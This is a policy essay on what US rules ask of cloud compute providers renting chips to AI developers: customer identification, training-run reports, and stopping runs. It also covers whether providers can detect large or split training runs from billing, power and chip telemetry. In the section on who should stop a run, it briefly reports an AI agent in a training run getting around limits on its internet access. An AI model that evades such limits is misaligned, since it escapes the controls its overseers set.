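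A provider would have had to write a customer identification program. In outline, it would collect an applicant's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and internet addresses, then determine whether the applicant and all its "beneficial owners" were Americans. If they were, the provider could stop there. If any of them was foreign, it would have to verify who they were, using documents or other evidence, until it could form "a reasonable belief" that it knew their true identity. The program would also have to explain when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account it could not verify. The provider would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with seven years in SB 1047.

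A beneficial owner was an individual who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it. If four foreigners owned an American company in equal shares, the provider would have had to identify all of them, but with five equal owners, each holding 20%, it would have had to identify only those with substantial control. Commerce did not define "substantial control" and asked the public what it should mean. The definition would have mattered for an American subsidiary of a large listed foreign company, because the subsidiary is legally an American customer and its parent may have no individual shareholder near 25%.

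Every year, the provider would have had to certify to Commerce that its program met the rules. The certification would have listed the provider's foreign resellers, the number of foreign customers whose identity it had not verified, and the tools it used to detect large training runs. A provider with a good enough system for preventing abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the duty to report training.

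Commerce had asked for comments on the original order in 2021 and received 21 responses. Many commenters supported record-keeping by a broad range of providers. Some doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, who know how to get around them, and others warned that foreign customers might move to foreign cloud companies.

### Duties passed on to foreign resellers

Commerce could not easily inspect resellers in other countries, so it proposed regulating them through their American suppliers. A provider would be allowed to do business only with foreign resellers that ran their own identification programs. It would have to collect information from each reseller, include it in a yearly filing, and give Commerce a copy of the reseller's program within ten days of a request. The provider would have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller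 was not meeting the program requirement. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

The provider would have had to judge whether a foreign company's compliance program was genuine and, if not, give up that company's business. Commerce asked about the contractual difficulties this could cause. The requirement to identify customers may also have stopped at the first reseller, since the proposal's preamble describes a foreign reseller as one with an account at an American provider. If that reseller rented to a second reseller, the proposal did not make clear who had to identify the second one's customers.

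### The report on foreign training runs

In AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) addresses training most directly in Section 7.308. The section would require a provider to report a transaction "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person if it resulted or could result in the training of a large model that might help with cyberattacks. The proposal gave examples, including finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation, but left the technical test, which might include an amount of computation, to later rules.

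The provider's duty depended on "knowledge", a term that Commerce took from its export regulations. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a regulator can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards facts or avoids learning them. A provider therefore did not have to search its customers' files, but it could not safely ignore what was in front of it. (The preamble also mentions penalties for a provider that "should know" of a transaction, which sounds like a stricter standard than the one in the rule.)

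It is unclear how much a provider would have had to suspect before it had to report a rental. If a foreign company rented 32,500 H100s for 90 days without explaining why, the provider would know that the rental *could* result in a very large model, and a transaction that could do so was reportable. On a literal reading, the size of the order might be enough. A narrower reading would require some sign that the customer planned to train a model. The proposal's examples suggest the narrower reading, since in each of them the company has agreed to the training or has reason to believe that its partner intends it.

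Those examples also clarify who must report and when. In one, an American company invests in a foreign company and pays partly in credits for its own computing service. It must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client in a building that a third company owns. The company that does the training must report, but the building's owner does not have to. The American company in this example does far more than supply chips, and it resembles the contractor that trained the bank's model in the earlier example, which the state laws would probably treat as a developer. In a third example, a model seems too small to require a report at first but turns out during training to be more capable than expected, and the duty to report begins at that point.

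The provider had 15 days to file after the transaction or after learning of it. A foreign reseller had 15 days to report to its American provider, which had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The report contained:

- the customer's name, address, ultimate owner, payment details, contact details and internet addresses
- an estimate of the operations used in the run
- the expected start and end dates
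- the training practices, including the model of chip
- the arrangements for protecting the weights, and any security breach in the last four years that had given someone unauthorized access to weights or source code.

A provider has the customer's details and the type of chip in its records, and it can calculate an upper limit for the number of operations. It can normally learn about a customer's past security breaches only by asking. Whoever filed the report had to certify that it was "true, correct, and complete", so the provider would have had to vouch for answers it could not check.

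Filing a report did not stop the run, and the customer did not need permission to train. Commerce had a separate power, called a special measure, to bar or restrict accounts for certain foreign persons or countries, but only over cyberattacks and only after a formal finding. Under the proposed text, providers would have had 180 days before they had to act on a finding, which is long enough to complete two 90-day training runs.

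The penalties were far heavier than those for operators in SB 1047. They came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives a president wide control over dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. For an unreported $100 million rental, the maximum would be $200 million, or 4,000 times what an operator risked for a first violation under SB 1047. A person who broke the rules willfully could go to prison for up to 20 years.

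### What the revocation of Executive Order 14110 changed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, but left his own 2021 order in place. The January 2024 proposal was based on both orders, and the revocation affected its parts differently.

| Part of the proposal | Order behind it | Position after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of foreign customers | 13984 | Basis remains |
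| Special measures | 13984 | Basis remains |
| Identification programs of foreign resellers | 14110 | Main basis gone |
| Reports on large training runs | 14110 | Basis gone |

So the part written specifically for AI lost its legal basis, but Commerce could still finish the part about hackers. It might also keep some of the duties for resellers, because the 2021 order covers any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of American infrastructure, and a reseller's customer is arguably a sub-lessee. No comparable argument supports the training reports, because the 2021 order is about who the customer is and whether it carries out cyberattacks. A president could bring those reports back with a new order, since both earlier orders relied on emergency powers that Congress had already granted.

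A March 2025 copy of AGORA still listed the proposal as not finalized, and no final rule appears to have followed by late 2026. An American cloud provider that rents a cluster to a foreign developer therefore seems to have no duty under the proposal to verify the developer's identity or report its training run.

### Reports from developers and cluster owners

In September 2024 Commerce published a second proposal in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required a report from any American person or company that did one of two things, or planned to within six months:

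- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a network faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

This definition was more precise than California's. Commerce excluded the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for sparse calculations and counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. The reporting threshold for a cluster is therefore about 101,000 H100s at the 16-bit peak or 50,500 at the 8-bit peak, and the 32,500 chips in the example would fall below it at either precision. The developer would still have had to report the run if it used more than 10^26 operations.

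Each quarter, a company sent Commerce a short notice of what it was doing or planning. Commerce then sent questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover the company's training plans, its security measures, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of tests in which people try to make a model misbehave. A company with nothing more to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

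Those questions suit a developer better than a company that only owns chips. Executive Order 14110 had asked cluster owners for the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. That list was not exhaustive, so Commerce could also have asked owners who their tenants were, but it did not propose to. If two developers had trained models in the same data center and only one had reported its run, Commerce would have learned from the owner's report that the cluster existed, but not that a second developer was using it.

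Unlike section 22604 and the customer checks of January 2024, the proposal covered companies that train on their own chips. A company such as Google or SpaceX would have had to report its large clusters whether it rented them out or used them itself. It is less clear whether a developer that rents a whole cluster for several years would have had to report it. If the developer had "come into possession" of the machines, both it and the owner would have had to report them.

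The two federal proposals would have divided reporting by the developer's nationality. American developers would have reported their own training runs under the September proposal. That proposal generally did not cover foreign developers, even those that rented machines in the United States. Cloud providers would have reported these developers' runs under the January proposal, standing in for developers that Commerce could not easily question. Providers would have had no duty to check on American developers.

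The reporting burden would have been modest. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. Commerce also noted that nearly all models then in use were below 10^26 operations, but that is much less true of the leading companies' new projects in 2026.

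Part of this scheme had already taken effect. On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. By September it had received answers from major developers and compute providers, according to WSGR's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024). So a few cloud companies have had to tell the US government about their part in AI development at least once.

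The quarterly reports apparently never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which relies on a copy from November 2024, lists the rule as not finalized. Two months later, the revocation removed the instruction to write it. The legal position differs slightly from that of the training reports in the January proposal, because the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national defense, gave the power to demand information, and an older order had delegated it to Commerce. Commerce could probably send out another survey without a new order on AI, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. It would have to justify the questions as a study of the defense industry, as it did in 2024.

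### What binds a compute provider at the end of 2026

| Measure | Duty for the compute provider | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, section 22604 | Check large customers, keep records, be able to shut them down | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Proposed; apparently not finalized |
| Commerce survey, January 2024 | Answer questions if selected | Carried out in 2024 |
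| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Report large clusters every quarter | Proposed; apparently not finalized |
| Remote Access Security Act | None yet; would extend export controls to remote use of chips | Bill in Congress |
| Export rule, November 2026 | Obtain a license for some large-scale access by restricted companies | In force |

The export rule, which concerns data centers outside the United States, took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). It is the only measure in the table that now places a continuing duty on compute providers. That duty depends on the customer's links to China and certain other countries and on the amount of computing power, so it can apply even if the customer never trains a model.

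The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over the remote use of American chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still described it as a proposal in mid-November. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

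## Should a compute supplier owe less than the developer?

Most American proposals to regulate compute providers have failed or stalled, so a legislature can decide almost from scratch what a provider should owe. The laws on developers don't cover providers, and even SB 1047 would have given providers much lighter duties than developers. Supporters of lighter duties argue that the provider doesn't make the decisions that shape a model, that it can't judge how dangerous the model is, and that heavy liability would make it pry into lawful customers' work or turn them away.

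### Do the reasons for lighter duties hold up?

In an ordinary rental, the provider doesn't choose the data, the training method or the release date. A company that rents out 32,500 chips for 90 days has about as much say over the model as a landlord has over a tenant's business. A law that held the provider responsible for the model would make it liable for decisions it could not have changed.

This is less true of a provider that works closely with its customer. It should have a developer's duties to the extent that its engineers help shape the model. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but a shareholder doesn't normally decide how a company trains its models. Their stakes are a good reason to double-check what they report about Anthropic, but not to hold them responsible for its models. Contractual rights probably matter more than shares, because a provider that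 can veto a release, or insist on one by a certain date, has a part in the decision even if it owns no stock.

A provider may be unable to judge a model's dangers because it has no access to the model or no staff who could assess it. Both are likely at a company that only rents out chips. Google and SpaceX, however, train rival models and have people who could assess a customer's. They lack access, which they could get by contract. For example, a provider that also sells the finished model to its own cloud customers could ask to test it first, as a careful distributor would. Testing during training is harder to arrange, because the developer would have to give unfinished weights to a competitor.

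None of the laws described so far makes a provider liable for a customer's model, so the worry about liability is a prediction, though a plausible one. A provider that faced a large penalty for a model it could not see would either demand to inspect it or refuse the customer. It would probably refuse the customers who bring in the least money, such as a university group or an unknown startup, whether or not they were the most dangerous. It would be much more reluctant to refuse a customer that pays $3.1 billion a month.

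With a partner or a very large customer, the greater risk is that the provider will overlook something. Heim and colleagues think the incentive to report falsely is unusually strong when the provider and the developer are the same company or have close financial ties, because both profit from fast progress. They suggest more outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, rules to keep the two companies sufficiently independent and, if necessary, antitrust limits on such partnerships.

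These are good reasons not to make an ordinary provider pay for the harm a customer's model does. They are much weaker against a duty to keep records, because a provider can keep records without controlling the model or having an opinion about it.

### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

The main argument for giving providers real duties is that governments have few ways to check what developers tell them. Heim and colleagues point out that oversight of the largest models relies heavily on the developers' own reports. A compute provider has separate records, and because one provider often serves several developers, a regulator can check many developers through a few companies. Other industries already do this kind of work for governments, such as airlines, which keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to board some people.

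The paper describes four possible roles for the provider. A securer protects models and data from theft and sabotage. A record keeper records who used its machines and how much. A verifier checks who its customers are and whether their reports match their use of the machines. An enforcer limits or cuts off customers that break the rules.

| Role | Possible with what the provider already holds or controls | Requires the customer's code, data or model |
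|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard the building, update the hardware's built-in software, keep customers' machines apart | Protect the customer's own software (normally the customer's job) |
| Record keeper | Keep account details, bills and chip-hours | Nothing |
| Verifier | Check identity, estimate the size and likely type of a job | Check the training data or whether a safety test took place |
| Enforcer | Slow or suspend an account | Block one particular model |

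Nothing in the middle column requires the provider to decide whether a model is dangerous. Estimating a job's type takes some technical interpretation, but only of how the machines are behaving.

Security is the easiest duty to justify, because only the provider controls the building and the network. Heim and colleagues think providers' current defenses are probably good enough against opportunistic thieves, if customers also do their part, but not against patient, well-funded experts. A law could also require the provider to tell the developer promptly about a break-in, which would close the gap in the state laws on incident reporting.

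Records would show a government how AI development is changing, connect accounts to real companies and help investigators after an incident. The provider could keep most of these records until a regulator had a reason to ask for them.

Verification can be quite simple. Suppose the law requires a report on any training run above a threshold, and a customer says it is training several small models that each fall below it. The provider would compare that statement with the customer's use of the machines and report a mismatch. Or, before providing access to a large block of chips, it could ask for proof that the developer had notified the government, which would only require someone to read a document.

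Heim and colleagues call their proposal a conceptual model, not a finished policy. They base it on analysis of what providers could do rather than on a trial. Their case is stronger for the first two roles, which mostly extend what cloud companies already do, than for the other two.

### Confidentiality, cost and foreign rivals

Developers keep some of their most valuable secrets on rented machines, and cloud providers make firm promises to protect them. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes the terms of the three largest providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon does not use customers' content without consent and discloses it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no back doors into its products. All three also offer confidential computing, which protects data even while the chip is processing it, so that the provider cannot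 read it.

Unlike a duty to inspect customers' work, a duty to keep the records in the middle column of the table would not break those promises. The records are still sensitive, because a rival that knew how many chips a developer was using, and since when, could make a good guess at when the developer's next model would be ready. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Providers would then share less information, but one that had invested in its customer could more easily keep quiet about a suspected violation.

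Compliance costs are hardest on small providers, which have fewer customers to spread them over, and Heim and colleagues accept that new rules could strengthen the largest cloud companies. A high threshold solves much of this problem. If a thorough customer check costs $100,000, that is less than 0.1% of the rent for the $137 million training run in the earlier example. But even a $20 check on a customer with a free trial account costs more than the provider earns from that customer. This objection therefore applies much more to Commerce's 2024 proposal, which set no minimum size for its identity checks, than to SB 1047. However, a customer may try to stay below a threshold by dividing its work among several providers.

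The fear of losing business abroad is partly about trust. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of a $180 billion world market for rented computing infrastructure. Chinese companies such as Huawei and Alibaba were competing with them in some countries, especially poorer ones. Commerce's proposal would have let the US government order an American provider to cut off certain foreign customers, and Allison and Triolo expected allied governments to worry about how it would use that power. A group of French experts had already warned President Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance" in AI.

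As an alternative, Allison and Triolo propose that developers report to their own governments, which would share some of the information with each other. Cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had notified its government. This would ease the fear of American control, but governments would still have to decide what to do about developers from countries outside the agreement.

It is hard to say how much business would move. Heim and colleagues call for research on the question but give no estimate. A developer of Anthropic's size couldn't leave quickly, because its contracts last many months and few companies could rent it hundreds of thousands of chips. Smaller customers could switch more easily, but a high threshold would exempt most of them.

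### Facts, opinions and searches under the US Constitution

In a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu raises the objection that a provider could challenge a reporting duty as compelled speech. The First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced.

Courts usually allow a government to require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu expects a report of a customer's name, payment details, dates and computing use to pass this test easily, because the provider already collects those facts to run its business. An assessment of whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks is closer to an opinion, because the provider may be unable to see the model and people may disagree about what counts as a dangerous ability. A court might apply a much stricter test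 to that requirement. Lu criticizes the Commerce proposal on this ground, because it required reports on models with certain capabilities without explaining who would determine those capabilities or how.

SB 1047's requirement to assess whether a customer intended to train a covered model would fall somewhere between recording facts and judging what a model could do. A provider that asked the customer and wrote down the answer would only be recording what the customer said. If it had to decide whether to believe the answer, it would be giving an opinion, though a narrower one than a judgment about the model.

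An order to break encryption would face the most serious challenge. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so the courts never settled whether the demand was lawful. Lu argues that forcing a cloud company to build a way around its own encryption would also be compelled speech, because code can express ideas and this code would contradict the company's public commitment to privacy. Lu thinks such an order would probably fail because it would expose all the company's customers to find a few dangerous ones. Some legal scholars disagree, arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect code that merely performs a function.

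Customers could object too, under the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. American courts give little protection to routine business records, such as the phone numbers a person has dialed, and Lu expects them to treat chip-hours the same way. Encrypted content would probably have much more protection. If a law forced a provider to search its customers' files, a court might treat the provider as an agent of the government and hold it to the same limits as the police. In cases about child abuse images, several courts have distinguished a duty to report what a company finds from a duty to search. The Commerce proposal only required providers to report what they knew, so Lu thinks it would not have turned them into government agents.

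These are predictions from cases about phones, email and advertising. I have some doubt about the line between facts and assessments, since banks have long had to report suspicious transactions, and suspicion is a kind of assessment. But unlike a bank, which can read the records it judges, a cloud company would be judging a model it can't see. Lu also concedes that the easiest figures to report may not be the best indicators of danger.

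### What bank checks cost, and what they catch

The proposals for compute providers borrow heavily from banking rules. American banks must identify their customers and the people who own corporate customers, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity.

LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, estimated that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022 and $274.1 billion worldwide. Egan and Heim cite these totals, which include much more than customer checks. They give no matching figure for the crime that the checks detect or prevent, so their comparison can't show whether the money is well spent.

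From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the rule that banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Reporting rose sharply afterwards, but so did evasion, with some customers spreading their money over several days or accounts. A rise in reports is therefore weak evidence that banks are catching more criminals. SB 1047's maximum penalty for an operator's first violation was $50,000, a tenth of the Bank of Boston's before adjusting for inflation, so it might not have changed much.

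Checking large compute customers should cost far less in total than checking bank customers, because there are so few large compute customers. If providers checked 200 customers a year at the assumed $100,000 each, they would spend $20 million, or about 0.05% of the American banking figure.

Identity checks carry over from banking fairly well, but reports of suspicious activity do not. A bank can see the amount of a payment, who sent it and who received it, and those facts may be suspicious in themselves. A compute provider sees a customer using many chips, as every large developer does. Banks also have the support of two international bodies that compute providers would have to start without. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes common standards, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange intelligence through the Egmont Group.

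### Two copyright cases about suppliers

American courts have recently considered how far a supplier is responsible for a customer's copyright infringement. The first case concerned Cox Communications, an internet provider with millions of customers. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a monitoring company notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of alleged piracy by its subscribers. Cox issued warnings and suspended some service, but music companies sued it for doing too little. A jury awarded them $1 billion in 2019. As Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*, an appeals court threw out that sum but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

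On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision and sent the case back to the appeals court. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is now liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe. The copyright owner must show that the provider encouraged the infringement or sold "a service tailored to infringement". Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued that other forms of secondary liability should remain available, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

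Under this test, a cloud company that knows a developer is training on pirated books does not become liable just by continuing to rent it chips. The ruling also removes one reason for a provider to avoid learning about its customers. If knowledge alone could make it liable, every extra record it kept about them would be a legal risk. But the decision concerns copyright and does not prevent a legislature from requiring identity checks or records.

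The second case involves a much closer relationship. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft, which has supplied OpenAI with computing power. In March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the newspapers pursue claims of contributing to infringement by the products' users, as Bloomberg Government reported in *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). After the Cox ruling, the Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

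The Times then sought to add an allegation that Microsoft had actively encouraged OpenAI's copying by building it a custom supercomputer, as Ars Technica reports in *NYT slams Microsoft for building copyright-infringing supercomputer for OpenAI* (2026). Judge Stein refused the change in August 2026. He found that the newspapers had not justified changing their case so late, as Whitford (2026) reports in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*.

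The judge therefore did not decide whether building a machine for a developer can make the supplier liable for how the developer trains its model. The Times would also have had difficulty on the merits, because a developer can use a supercomputer customized for training on licensed text as well as on copied articles. A claim would be much stronger with proof that the supplier had urged the developer to copy particular works or helped select them. The argument for lighter duties is likewise persuasive only as long as the supplier stays out of the developer's decisions.

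### Who should be able to stop a run?

The developer is the obvious party to stop a training run, since it has the test results and can save a checkpoint first. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it announced a broader pause after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It is unclear whether any company that rents chips to OpenAI helped with either pause, but OpenAI would not have needed the help, because whoever runs the training software can stop it.

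The harder case is a developer that doesn't see the danger or doesn't want to stop. Its provider could suspend the account, but would risk a lawsuit and might have a conflict of interest. A regulator or a court is better placed to decide whether to suspend the account, and the provider is well placed to carry out that decision.

Heim and colleagues say that the US government would need new legal powers to make providers halt training or deployment, and a process for appeals and corrections. They suggest that a stop might be justified if a developer used more computation than its approval allowed, if a deployed model was actively causing harm, or if the developer was on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties under special export restrictions.

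| Reason to stop | Main evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Too much computation | Chip-hours and the terms of the approval | Provider and regulator |
| Developer on the Entity List | Identity and ownership records | Provider and government |
| Model in service causing harm | Incident reports and logs | Victims, developer and sometimes the provider |
| Dangerous ability found during training | Test results | Developer |

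Even the first of these needs care. In the earlier example, the provider could calculate only an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^26 operations for a run that used 10^26. If the developer had approval for 2 × 10^26, the run would wrongly appear to violate it. The regulator should therefore ask for the developer's count before ordering a stop, unless the danger is immediate.

A mistaken pause in training is expensive but usually reversible. At $1.95 per chip-hour, 32,500 chips cost about $1.5 million a day, so three lost days would cost roughly $4.6 million in rent. It would make sense to allow a few days' pause in training on fairly modest evidence, but require much stronger evidence for a longer stop or for shutting down a model that people rely on.

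The developer would need a hearing within days and, if the regulator was wrong, compensation for the lost time. The provider would need protection from lawsuits for obeying the order. The order should forbid the provider to rent the idle machines to someone else or delete the checkpoints. Otherwise a developer that won its appeal might wait months for another cluster or have to restart training from the beginning.

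None of this works the same way for a company that trains on its own chips, because no outside provider can carry out the order. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such companies. A regulator that wanted to stop a training run at one of these companies would probably need its own people in the data center to confirm that the machines had stopped.

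## Can a cloud provider tell that a customer is training a large model?

A cloud provider can calculate from its billing records the most computation a customer could have used, but finding out what the customer used it for is harder. A law with a compute threshold usually depends on both, since a company that uses 10^26 operations to answer the public's questions has no training run to report. The provider can probably determine both well enough when an honest customer rents a large reserved cluster. There is much weaker evidence that it can do so when customers disguise their training or divide it among several providers.

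### What the provider sees without opening customer data

Many providers already collect more than billing records, including data on how busy a customer's machines are and how those machines communicate. Heim and colleagues learned this in six interviews with commercial providers in 2023 and 2024.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours rented | An upper limit on the computation | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
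| Network layout | Whether the chips could work on one job together | Whether they did |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are cooperating, and in what rhythm | The purpose of the job |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Whether users or distant machines are involved | What the data contain |
| Power draw | How hard the machines are working, and in what rhythm | The number of operations |
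| Counters on the chips | Each chip's activity, memory use and temperature | The code, data and model |

None of these signals identifies training by itself, but together they can be quite distinctive. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy fairly steadily, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the internet. A public-facing service, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users, and its load normally rises and falls during the day.

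Training has a distinctive pattern of power use. All the chips calculate and then exchange results at the same moments, so their power use rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only about 3% of power capacity free for adding more servers. Servers that answered users' questions peaked at different times and left about 21% free.

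Customers can hardly alter the billing data, because the provider creates it. They can change how their software uses the chips and the network, though this usually slows it down. The counters are the least dependable signal on dedicated machines, where the customer installs its own operating system and may control the software that reads them. The provider would still have its network and power data.

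### 4,000 chips for 60 days

Suppose a customer rents 4,000 H100 chips for 60 days and doesn't explain why. At the 16-bit peak speed, the chips could perform

4,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 5,184,000 ≈ 2 × 10^25

operations. At 40% of peak, they would perform about 8 × 10^24. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25, which lies between the two figures. If the customer used the whole cluster for one training run, it crossed the line only if the chips averaged more than about 49% of their peak. The bill doesn't show whether they did.

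Both figures double with 8-bit numbers, so even a run at 40% of peak comes to 1.6 × 10^25 operations. The invoice for 5.76 million chip-hours would be the same.

Counters on the chips can narrow the estimate by showing how busy the chips were. The result is still an upper limit, because some of the operations may have gone into failed experiments or another job.

Power readings can leave room for a lot of hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much undeclared work an operator could add to its declared work before the total energy looked too high. The energy needed for one operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, in the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's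 full capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The strictest additional checks, which included rerunning the declared work under known conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059. If that fraction held for the 4,000 H100s, about 1.2 × 10^24 operations could still go unnoticed.

A provider's estimate is therefore most useful for ruling customers out. If the upper limit, calculated using the chips' fastest usable number format, is below the threshold, the customer can't have crossed it on those machines. Otherwise, someone has to ask the customer which format it used and what share of the chips' peak speed it achieved.

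### The same job at two providers

A customer could split the job equally between two providers, either by renting from both at the same time or by using one for the first half of the run and the other for the second.

| Arrangement | Rental at each provider | Upper limit at each | At 40% of peak | Time to reach 10^25 at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 4,000 chips, 60 days | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8.2 × 10^24 | 73 days |
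| Two at the same time | 2,000 chips, 60 days | 1.03 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 146 days |
| Two in turn | 4,000 chips, 30 days | 1.03 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 | 73 days |

In both versions that split the run, a provider's estimate would reach 10^25 operations only if it assumed that the chips ran at about 98% of their peak, which no real training run achieves. Each provider could reasonably and correctly conclude that the customer had stayed below the threshold on that provider's machines, even though the two halves together may have exceeded it.

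Heim and colleagues recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the total, partly for this reason. When the customer uses the providers in turn, each supplies all 4,000 chips, so it can see that the customer is working at the pace of a larger run. When the customer uses both at once, the pace at each is halved, and network traffic is the better clue. The two halves of the run have to exchange results, so each provider might notice regular transfers to the same outside addresses. However, newer training methods exchange results much less often. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet did so only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). The paper concludes that a divided run would be hard to detect unless providers shared information.

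Rival companies may be wary of sharing customer records. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to explain how providers could share them without breaking antitrust law. It might be simpler for each provider to report its large customers to a regulator, which would add up the figures. This works only if the providers identify a shared customer as the same one, which they may not do if it buys through a reseller or an unfamiliar subsidiary.

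### Training across distant sites and many owners

Some developers have spread training much more widely than across two providers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could contribute machines, and participants joined and left during the run. It appears to be the largest run of this kind as of 2026. Earlier ones reached about 10 billion parameters, the figure that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still gives.

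Covenant-72B was almost certainly small beside a frontier run. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. For a model of this size, a trillion tokens come to

6 × (72 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 4.3 × 10^23

operations, less than half of one percent of 10^26. The model would have needed about 23 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's 10^25.

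The gap may narrow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that decentralized training is growing around 20-fold a year. It concludes that such training is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of computing power this decade. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations stay fixed as the frontier moves, so a decentralized run could reach them without reaching the frontier. A run that used 4.3 × 10^23 operations would have to grow only 23-fold to reach the EU threshold of 10^25, slightly more than one year's growth at that pace.

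A single company can also train across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they try this. If one provider owned all the sites, it could easily add up the chip-hours, but if several did, the regulator would face the two-provider problem on a larger scale.

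Duties on cloud providers are even harder to apply to an open network like Covenant-72B's. Some participants may own their machines, and others may rent a few from a cloud company. If a rule covered only customers who rent enough computing power for an entire large training run, as SB 1047's did, cloud companies might have no customer to check.

### How well can software recognize training?

A provider that knows how many chips a customer used still has to work out the type of job. Researchers have tried to automate this by training classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to sort jobs into types. Heim and colleagues describe earlier classifiers that reached about 95% accuracy. They doubt that this accuracy would hold in a commercial cloud, because the researchers who built the classifiers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also think a 5% error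 rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

The broadest recent test is Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, from a single laptop chip to groups of eight in a data center. The runs included training, answering questions, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, their software read nine built-in measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, none of which reveals the customer's code or data. A classifier using these measurements was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work.

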